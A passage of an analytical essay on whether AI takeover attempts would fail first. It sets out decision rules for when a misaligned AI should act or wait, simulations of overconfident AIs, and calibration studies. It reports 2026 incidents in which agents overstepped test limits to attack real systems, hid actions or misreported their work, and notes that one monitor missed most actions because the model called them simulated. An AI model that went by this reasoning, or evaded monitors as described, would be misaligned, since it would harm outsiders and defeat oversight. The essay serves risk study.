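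She also thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning instances that keep running inside an AI company without its permission, and that this could plausibly lead to a takeover. METR had judged in its earlier risk report that agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust.

Some readers took her to be predicting a takeover in six months. One listed ways it might happen and thought most would not be available by then. Another, who had read her later clarifications, replied that the six months referred only to the first stage, and that later stages depended on companies and governments continuing to hand work to the compromised systems. On that reading, the takeover could fail at many points, though people would also have many chances to miss what was happening.

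A different reply questioned whether "rogue" was the right word, since the agents may have been trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating and deceiving the scoring system helped. This fits what Wijk and colleagues found about the agents' motives. Motive matters for the count because agents that want a passing score have no reason to continue once they have one, while agents seeking control would have a reason to try again. Cotra would presumably answer that the same agents could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scoring system. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the interview *Ajeya Cotra*, that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

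Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, argues that coordination among current models could also help later models take over, for example by leaving a lasting foothold inside an AI company. If so, a weaker model could make many attempts at one part of a takeover, and a stronger model could use what it left behind in a single attempt at the whole. A forecaster would then be wrong to restart the count of attempts with each new model.

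## When an AI that has never practised would try

An AI that has never tried to seize power has never found out how well it can do so, so lack of practice affects both its chances of success and its judgement of them.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose an AI gets what it wants only if a takeover succeeds, and a failed attempt would be its last. It should act now if

*p*₁ > *p*₂ × *q*

Here *p*₁ is the AI's chance of success now, *p*₂ is its chance if it waits, and *q* is the chance that it will still be able to act by then. If the AI has a 10% chance now, would have a 60% chance later, and has a 15% chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 9% chance of success, so it does better to act now. These figures aren't especially extreme. If a developer had a 10% chance of replacing its model each month, the model would have about a 15% chance of lasting eighteen months.

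This AI would expect to fail nine times out of ten, but trying would still be rational given its goals. A first attempt can therefore fail even if the AI has misjudged nothing.

The rule uses the AI's own estimates, so overconfidence can make the AI act too early. Doubling both estimates wouldn't change its choice, but a chance can't exceed 100%, so an overconfident AI can inflate a low present chance by a larger factor than a high later one. Suppose its true chance of success is 3% now and 60% later, and it has a 40% chance of lasting until then. Waiting gives it a 24% chance of success, which is far better than acting now. If it believes its chances are 40% now and 90% later, waiting seems to give it only a 36% chance, so it acts, with a true chance of 3%.

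The rule also leaves out whatever an AI would get by never trying. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares an AI that seizes control at once with one that keeps working for people who might shut it down. The AI earns a reward *r* at each step and values each step at a fraction *γ* of the one before. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step, and seizing control has a one-off cost *C*. The two choices are worth

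cooperating: *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

seizing control: *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

When *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* − *C*, so the AI should seize control unless the cost *C* is above about 49*r*.

But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, and anyone making the no-practice argument would reject that assumption. Even if the only downside of trying is that failure leaves the AI with nothing, trying beats cooperating only when the chance of success is above about 51%. An AI without practice might well have a lower chance than that. If people were ten times as likely to shut the AI down at each step, the threshold would drop to about 9%, because cooperating would be worth much less.

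In Saklakov's model, the AI should act either immediately or never, because nothing improves its odds. An AI that is getting stronger can also wait. It gains by waiting as long as the proportional growth rate of its chance of success exceeds its risk of losing the opportunity per unit of time. An AI with a 90% chance of success can gain at most 10 percentage points by waiting, so it should act if waiting carries more than a 10% risk of losing the opportunity.

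### Why waiting is risky for an AI

Further training might change the AI's goals, and a later version might then seize power and use it for something the present version doesn't want. The loss would be smaller if the new goals were similar to the old ones. The developer might also abandon the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a competitor's better model or a change of chief executive. People might discover its plans, or another AI with different goals might act first.

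An AI might be able to reduce some of these risks, for example by influencing its own training so that its goals survived. If it couldn't do that before it became able to attempt a takeover, the first AI with any real chance of success might have reason to try rather than wait, even though it was still worse than people at many things.

Researchers who discuss these risks online disagree about whether such an AI would weigh them sensibly. One expected some systems to try too early and others to wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would reason quite well. The reply was that an AI might reason well about the world but badly about its own goals and future versions, because training hadn't selected for the second kind of reasoning.

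An AI that missed its own chance to seize power could still have its goals achieved if its successors shared them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives reasons to doubt that they would by default. (A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and acts strategically to further them.) The next model might have very different goals, and an early AI that tried to pass on its own would have to do so covertly, when its developer had already failed to give a model the goals it intended, even without having to hide the attempt.

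Redwood Research imagines an AI in March 2028 that wants power and is realistic about its prospects. It finds several security weaknesses in its data centre, but none leads to a plan worth the risk of getting caught, so it never tries. In December the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, which eventually takes over. The first AI gained nothing by holding back, and people missed the warning that an attempt would have given them.

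Redwood Research suggests offering such an AI a deal. If it revealed its misalignment and helped make later models safe, a foundation set up to further its interests would receive a donation. A deal can work only if the AI knows how unlikely it is to succeed. An AI with a 1% chance of success should accept an offer that it values at 5% of a successful takeover, but it will refuse if it thinks its chance is 10%.

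Knowing that takeover is difficult could also stop an AI from starting to scheme. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith points out that the chance of failure reduces the value of pretending to be aligned now to try later, especially for an AI with other priorities. If an AI found escape easy but takeover hard, its behaviour would depend on whether it valued escape alone. He adds that people who expect human defences to be fragile against advanced AI will think the deterrent effect is modest.

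### The most overconfident AI goes first

When many AIs are plotting separately, the one with the worst judgement may matter most. A pseudonymous blogger illustrated this with a simulation of a thousand misaligned AIs. Each estimates how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of winning, say 80%. The estimates average 10 years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds of the AIs guess between 8 and 12.

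Most of these AIs would do reasonably well if they got the chance, but the first attempt comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. In the simulation, that attempt most often came after about 3.8 years. An estimate that low is 3.1 standard deviations below the average, which should happen about once among the thousand AIs.

With fewer AIs, the lowest estimate is less extreme. With 10 AIs, the first attempt most often came after about 7.5 years, and almost never after 10 or more. With 3 AIs, a well-timed first attempt becomes plausible, because there is a one in eight chance that all three estimate at least 10 years. The chance that one of them moves four or more years early is about one in fifteen.

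The blogger also simulated releasing the AIs one after another over five years. As the AIs improved, the preparation they needed fell from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attempt came 1.7 years in and was 7.6 years premature. The early AIs had the least accurate estimates and could act before the later ones were released.

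In the simulation, the first attempt can be rash even if the typical AI is not. How rash depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is that the AIs make independent errors. Copies of one model share errors, so a thousand copies may behave more like a handful of separate AIs. If nine tenths of the variance in the estimates came from one error that all the AIs shared, the first attempt would typically come after about eight years, and there would be about a one-in-seven chance that it came no earlier than it should. A shared error could also make every AI too cautious or every AI too bold.

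A very rapid gain in ability would leave little time for rash attempts by weak systems. The blogger considers such a jump extremely unlikely, but a milder version of this effect appears in another of the simulations. In that simulation, the blogger spread the releases over 50 years, and the preparation needed fell from 100 years to 1. Later models were ready before the overoptimistic dates the early models had set, so the first attempt was well timed. Cutting the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70 was enough to make the first attempt premature again. The AIs do best when ability improves quickly and the early models' errors are small compared with the time they need.

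Each simulated AI also makes one estimate and sticks to it. A real AI could reassess and notice that it wasn't ready. But if it acted the first time an assessment came out in favour of trying, frequent reassessment would give it more chances to try before it was ready.

A premature attempt could succeed. An AI that needs 10 years to reach an 80% chance of success might still have quite a good chance if it moves after 9. The blogger didn't model how quickly the chance falls for earlier attempts, so the simulation is better evidence about when an AI would try than about whether it would succeed.

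### How well models predict their own success

The simulated AIs are right on average about their chances of success, but recent calibration tests suggest that real models aren't. These tests compare a model's stated chances of success with its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model that gives itself a 70% chance on each of a hundred tasks would complete about 70 of them.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. Each success earned a dollar and each failure cost a dollar. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Every model overestimated its ability, even after seeing its own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made money, mostly by becoming more cautious. It got no better at telling which tasks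 it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. An AI that applied the act-or-wait rule to inflated estimates would make the same mistake.

Later studies tested newer models on harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked three leading models to review software fixes and estimate the chance that each was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models for a forecast before they began tasks that involved typing computer commands. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at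 least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and the model worked on the rest for almost three weeks.

| Model | What it forecast | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Whether finished software fixes were correct (Kaddour and colleagues) | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The same | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 61% | 27% |
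| GLM-5.2 | Its success at computer tasks, before starting (Suvarna and colleagues) | About 86% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | The same | About 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Its success at open problems it had chosen (Khaitan and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |

The last gap is probably so large partly because the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the tasks they feel surest about also tends to pick the ones they have overrated most. An AI planning a takeover would be subject to the same bias when choosing its most promising plan, and again when deciding when to act.

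The model's forecasts for the mathematical problems still contained useful information. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. An AI like this would badly misjudge its chances but would tend to prefer better opportunities to worse ones. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts on software tasks distinguished successes from failures much less well. Depending on the model and the method, a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

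They also found that models from different companies make the same misjudgements. Before any work began, the three models agreed on whether a fix would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. The thousand simulated AIs would therefore be less independent than they look, even if they came from several developers. But if the AIs are all overconfident, the typical one would try too soon, so an early attempt doesn't require a thousand AIs and one that happens to overestimate its chances.

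An AI could try to protect itself by waiting until it was nearly certain of success. The blogger replied that not every AI would be so cautious, and that an AI that cared enough about the prize might accept odds of a million to one. The AI's near-certainty could also be wrong, since it would itself be an estimate. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 99% chance of success on average, but it succeeded 22% of the time, so a rule of waiting for 99% confidence would hardly have stopped it from trying.

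It is hard to judge how far these results apply to takeover. Suvarna and colleagues found that every model lowered its forecasts on the harder of two task sets, but by less than its success rate fell. If that pattern continued, models would be most overconfident about the hardest tasks. But none of these studies asked about a task that people would resist, and models may find it easier to recognise that a takeover is far beyond them than to spot a subtle bug. The studies also don't compare models with humans on the same tasks. Khaitan and colleagues remark that human mathematicians are also poor at predicting their own success, and often spend years on problems they never solve.

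Models' calibration could improve. In Barkan and colleagues' coding test, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident, although the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, asking models to look for bugs instead of checking that a fix was correct reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted small models' success better from their internal states than from the text they produced, so models may contain better information about their prospects than they report.

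Developers can also train an AI directly for calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent estimates at each step how likely it is to complete the whole task, and its estimates are compared with the eventual result. This needs finished attempts with known results, which exist for ordinary tasks but not for takeovers. An AI might learn general caution this way and still be unable to check its estimate of whether a takeover would succeed. That caution would help narrow Juggins's incompetence gap, since the AI would attempt fewer things it couldn't do.

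### Why mistaken AIs have not already tried

If AIs overrate themselves this much, perhaps some of them should already have tried to seize power. The argument begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable AI will tend to seek it. Saklakov draws on a proof that, in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals avoids shutdown. The proof applies to an agent that chooses perfectly, but an error-prone agent with the same tendency should sometimes wrongly conclude that it could take over, and try.

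A critic who made this argument in an online discussion added that researchers who look inside models should at least find them often considering takeover and rejecting it as unrealistic. He knew of no evidence that models do this. He concluded that training doesn't produce AIs that think about seizing power, and that more data and larger models might not change that.

Defenders of the theory replied that today's AIs are weak at pursuing long-term aims and have less consistent preferences about the future than most people, who don't pursue their own aims very hard either. The critic asked why the theory would apply to later AIs if developers kept training them in roughly the same way. One possible answer is that training is changing, because reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards persistence in a way that predicting text does not. That is a prediction about future training, and nobody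 has shown that such training would produce a desire for control.

Another participant compared chatbots to actors, arguing that a model playing an office worker has no more reason to plan world domination than a real office worker does, even one who makes mistakes all the time. The critic agreed, and expected stronger models to play the part better. Someone else objected that office workers don't think about ruling the world because they have no means of doing it, and would think about it more if they became president. On that view, a model might first think about seizing power when it gained the means to do so.

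Whether an AI would try also depends on how far it overestimates its chances. Putting the chance of fixing a bug at 73% when it is really 35% is a much smaller error than seeing a realistic chance of takeover when the true figure is one in a billion. Redwood Research's imaginary AI does nothing because it sees no plan worth the risk, and a fairly overconfident AI might reach the same conclusion. But some errors are enormous. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. A few errors of that size about takeover would be enough to make an AI that wanted to take over try it.

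The agents that attacked Hugging Face are only a partial counterexample. They misjudged what their task required and broke rules to complete it, but they weren't trying to seize control.

The critic's explanation affects the simulation as well as the theory, because all thousand simulated AIs are plotting from the start. If present models never consider takeover, their poor judgement can't lead to a rash attempt. The first attempt could only come from a later model that did consider it, and that model might already be much stronger and better at judging its chances. Clumsy early attempts are therefore most likely if AIs want power well before they are able to take it.

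## What failed attempts, or their absence, show

If an AI that had never practised would probably botch a takeover, people should see botched attempts before they see a successful one. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of a recognised failure, people would catch the AI before it succeeded about 91% of the time. Such a failure could serve as a warning shot, meaning a failed attempt or smaller harmful act by an AI that alerts people while they can still respond. Nobody has recognised a takeover attempt so far. But AI systems broke into other people's computers several times in 2026, and how people handled those incidents is probably the best guide to how they would handle something worse.

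### What a warning shot has to do

A failure helps people prevent a later takeover only if it meets four conditions:

- People notice it.
- They trace it to the AI's own aims. If they blame a software bug or a badly designed test, they will fix only the bug or the test.
- They act on it, in a way that makes later attempts rarer or less likely to work.
- It teaches them something that still holds for stronger systems.

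If a failure had a 70% chance of meeting each condition, given that it had met the earlier ones, it would have only a 24% chance of meeting all four. So someone can be confident that failures will come first and still doubt that people will get a useful warning.

People also disagree about what counts as a warning shot. Some writers on AI risk would count only real harm done by a model that its developer has released, which excludes bad behaviour in a laboratory test. One suggested calling a warning convincing only if it made more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development, and nothing in 2026 seems to have come close. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents that developers should identify and report, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that early warning shots may be hard to identify while definitions of loss of control remain unclear.

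### How long the incidents went unnoticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

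In these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application.

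The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Claude did the last stage of that scan, so a blind spot shared by copies of Claude could have affected the result, although the scan found the four known cases again.

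OpenAI was also slow. In spring, its agents took over DseWiki, a German website for programmers, and turned it into their own forum. This became known only in September, according to CNews' Russian-language article *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

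A case in September went better. An OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. A second model, assigned by OpenAI to monitor the first, raised the alarm, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, also in Russian.

Anthropic has since tried its monitors on the old incidents. Its new monitors, which watch tests as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which checks records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

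Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal their actions. An AI that intended to seize power presumably would try to conceal its actions, so people might recognise a smaller share of its failures than these cases suggest. But a serious takeover attempt would have to affect much more than a few companies' servers, and people tend to notice large disruptions sooner.

### Whose aims the agents were pursuing

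In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic took this back, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

In the meantime, its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the records, changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results, without the preceding steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and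 it attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had originally realised its mistake and stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly. It calls both of these misalignment, but this report uses the word more narrowly, and every model was working on the task it had been given. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models will harm outsiders to finish a task and will find reasons to ignore signs that they should stop, but much weaker evidence that a model wants power.

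A forecaster can still learn something from them. Suppose she starts with a 40% chance that a developer's model is misaligned in the narrower sense. She thinks an incident like these would happen 90% of the time with such a model, and 60% of the time with one that merely tries too hard at its tasks. After seeing an incident, she should raise her estimate to 50%.

The incidents that OpenAI has confirmed on US government websites also look like over-eager work on assigned tasks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes agents that OpenAI had set to search federal sites over the summer. They found access keys at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet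 without being asked. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into the Education Department's site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

METR's risk report in May had already documented 44 incidents in which agents running on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted against their users' intentions. The agents broke out of test environments, invented results and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. The attempts at hiding are the most worrying for anyone relying on failures being visible.

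METR wants investigators to find out what motivated such behaviour, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and to require access to the models and their training data. Most incidents will not be investigated this fully, so people will often have to respond without knowing whose aims an agent was pursuing.

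### What companies and governments did

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, which Condon calls its second halt in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to CNews, The Register asked how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds. But several of the 2026 incidents lasted days or stayed hidden for months, so the time it takes someone to decide to intervene matters far more than those 35 seconds.

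OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authority and at telling users what work it had done. The company released a successor within two months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

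The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is not a clear improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had found a similar fault in the shelved GPT-6.1, but the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6.1.

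Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Under new rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside testers must check that a test environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems are off limits. In October the company gave six METR employees much the same access as its own risk staff. METR may publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a document supplied by Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication.

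There has been less agreement about slowing down. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination on the speed of development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

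The US government's main step was a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it. Nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes the administration as encouraging companies to police themselves. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

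Meanwhile, development sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of that period came before Amodei's appeal, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignored him. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

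Warnings that companies design in advance can be as disputable as incidents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why a warning may not slow a race

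Companies responded to the incidents mainly by closing the gaps that had allowed them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt everyone. Its theoretical argument suggests that even a much worse incident might not slow development.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose winning is worth *V* to a developer, a disaster would cost it *D*, and its own system has a chance *π* of being safe. If it doesn't deploy its system, a rival will deploy one that has a chance *π*′ of being safe. The two choices are worth

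deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*′)*D*

and the advantage of going first is the difference between them:

*πV* + (*π* − *π*′)*D*

If both systems are equally safe, *D* drops out, so learning that a disaster would be worse than expected doesn't change the advantage of going first. If the developer thinks its own system is safer, a larger *D* increases that advantage. With *V* at 100, *π* at 80% and *π*′ at 70%, the advantage is 90 when *D* is 100 and 180 when *D* is 1,000. A frightening incident could therefore speed up a race between developers who each think their own system is safer.

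The result depends on the rival deploying whatever happens. If the rival would stop too, not deploying means that nobody deploys, which is worth zero. Deploying is then worth 60 when *D* is 100 but −120 when *D* is 1,000, so a developer that learned *D* was 1,000 would stop. On this view, a warning shot is useful mainly if it leads to an agreement, or to laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause. Support from several of Amodei's competitors suggests that an agreement is possible, but by November they had no binding agreement.

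People may also get used to incidents. The same event can look like a warning to one person and an easily patched bug to another, and Anthropic moved from roughly the second view to calling its incidents "valuable warning shots". If a weak attempt does little damage and ends in a confusing argument over blame, the next one may get less attention. Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against this worry, at least in the short run, because Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

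### Lessons for stronger systems

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that its models might behave like this. The company had never run a hacking exercise that was ambiguous about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, but it now has such tests. In its recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

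The investigation also produced some evidence about causes. Developers can train a model on tasks that are impossible by design and reward it for giving up. Anthropic had dropped some of these tasks from Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and it now considers that a mistake. It later resumed training from an earlier stage with more tasks designed to teach good behaviour. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

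In another experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks. It then attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested for comparison did. Rewarding small-scale cheating in training apparently makes a model more willing to do serious harm, and developers could apply that lesson to larger models.

That lesson is about recklessness, though, and a model that wanted power and was prepared to wait might accept an impossible task gracefully and pass all the new tests. Anthropic acknowledges that future models may recognise when they are being tested and behave better then. According to documentation that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra already showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He argues that similar alignment scores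 are bad news in that case, because the same score becomes less trustworthy with each generation.

Accounts of failures may also end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 run so that other researchers could study it, and any developer that collects text from the web may pick it up. Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about misbehaving AI can make a model more inclined to choose misaligned actions. The effect on ability may matter more. Premise 3 of the no-practice argument is that no record exists of an AI succeeding at takeover, but a published account of a failure at least shows what didn't work and how people found out. A later AI trained on it would start with something like the notes that Juggins thinks it would lack.

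Developers can filter such documents out of their own training data, but they can't easily remove all the discussion that follows. Secrecy also has drawbacks. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might still not know about its own incidents. Publishing seems worthwhile for incidents as mild as these, although the case for publishing details of how people detect misbehaviour is weaker.

The most general objection is that people would still face a first critical try after a weaker AI's attempt failed. They might learn from the failure, improve their safeguards and delay stronger systems. But if they eventually build an AI that could take over if it chose to, they will depend on its motives, and they will have tested their methods only on AIs that couldn't take over. Expecting warning shots is a reason to think that people may never build such an AI, or may build it later and more carefully,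 but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they built one.

Critics of Yudkowsky reply that he underrates how much people can learn from non-fatal failures. His defenders agree that people will learn something but question whether they will learn enough. That depends on why the weaker AI failed. If it failed because it was impatient, developers may train the impatience out of its successors without changing those successors' goals.

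### What it means to see no attempt

A forecaster also has to decide how reassuring it is that nobody has yet recognised a takeover attempt. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned and impulsive, 20% that it is misaligned and patient, and 60% that it is not misaligned. She then estimates how likely each kind is to go a year without an apparent attempt. For the AI that is not misaligned, she puts this at 98% instead of 100%, because people might mistake something else for an attempt.

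| Kind of AI | Starting estimate | Chance that nobody sees an attempt | Estimate after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and impulsive | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Misaligned and patient | 20% | 90% | 22.8% |
| Not misaligned | 60% | 98% | 74.6% |

She multiplies the previous two columns to get 0.02, 0.18 and 0.588, then divides each product by their sum, 0.788, to get the last column. Her estimate of misalignment falls only from 40% to about 25%, and the patient kind accounts for 90% of that remaining probability. A second quiet year with the same chances would lower her estimate only to 22%, because the impulsive kind would already be very unlikely.

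With the same numbers, a recognised attempt would be far more informative, raising her estimate of misalignment from 40% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that people see every attempt, which the late discoveries of 2026 make doubtful. If they missed half of them, a year with no detected attempts would lower her estimate only from 40% to about 34%. Tests in which a model attempts nothing are even weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak support for most of the steps that could lead to a loss of control, but advises policymakers to treat this as a baseline for monitoring and not as an upper limit on the risk.

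A year with no observed attempts should also change what kind of attempt she expects. The no-practice argument is strongest against an impulsive AI, which would try before it was ready, like the overconfident first mover in the simulation of a thousand AIs. A patient AI would wait for better odds. Such a year should therefore make her think an attempt is less likely, but more likely to succeed if it happens.

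The absence of an attempt would mean more if the AI were already strong enough to have a real chance of success. A patient misaligned AI would then have less reason to wait, and might have only a 30% chance of going another year without an attempt. If the year passed without one, her estimate of misalignment would fall from about 25% to 9%. Some people find this encouraging, because an AI that could plausibly win and does nothing hostile may not be hostile. But collecting this evidence would require running such an AI for a year, with a one in four chance, on her estimate, that it was misaligned.

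## Combining the judgements into one estimate

Forecasters usually have to give an estimate now, without a year's evidence about how a strong AI behaves. The estimate has to cover later attempts as well as the first, because catching one AI doesn't prevent a later and perhaps stronger one from succeeding.

### The formula

Assume that some misaligned AI does try to take over. Each attempt has a chance *s* of success and a chance *d* of ending in a recognised failure, so the AI succeeds before people catch it with a chance of *s* / (*s* + *d*). If people catch it first, the outcome depends on *r*, the chance that they respond well enough to stop later attempts, and *q*, the chance that a later attempt succeeds if they don't. The total chance of a takeover is

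*s* / (*s* + *d*) + *d* / (*s* + *d*) × (1 − *r*) × *q*

Suppose *s* is 5%, *d* is 45% and *q* is 30%. The AI then has a 10% chance of succeeding before people catch it. If *r* is 90%, later attempts add 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 2.7 percentage points, and the total is about 13%. If *r* is 50%, they add 13.5 points and the total is about 24%. The first AI is equally likely to fail in both cases, so how reassuring its failure is depends heavily on how people respond.

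These numbers and the other inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured *s*, *d*, *r* or *q* for a takeover. The formula helps show how the separate judgements fit together and which matter most.

Writing *a* for *s* / (*s* + *d*) and *b* for (1 − *r*) × *q* turns the formula into

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

People keep control only if they catch the first AI and no later one succeeds, so the total chance of a takeover can't be lower than *a* or *b*. With *r* at 50% and *q* at 30%, *b* is 15%, and the total would be 15% even if the first AI had no chance of succeeding.

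### Choosing *r* and *q*

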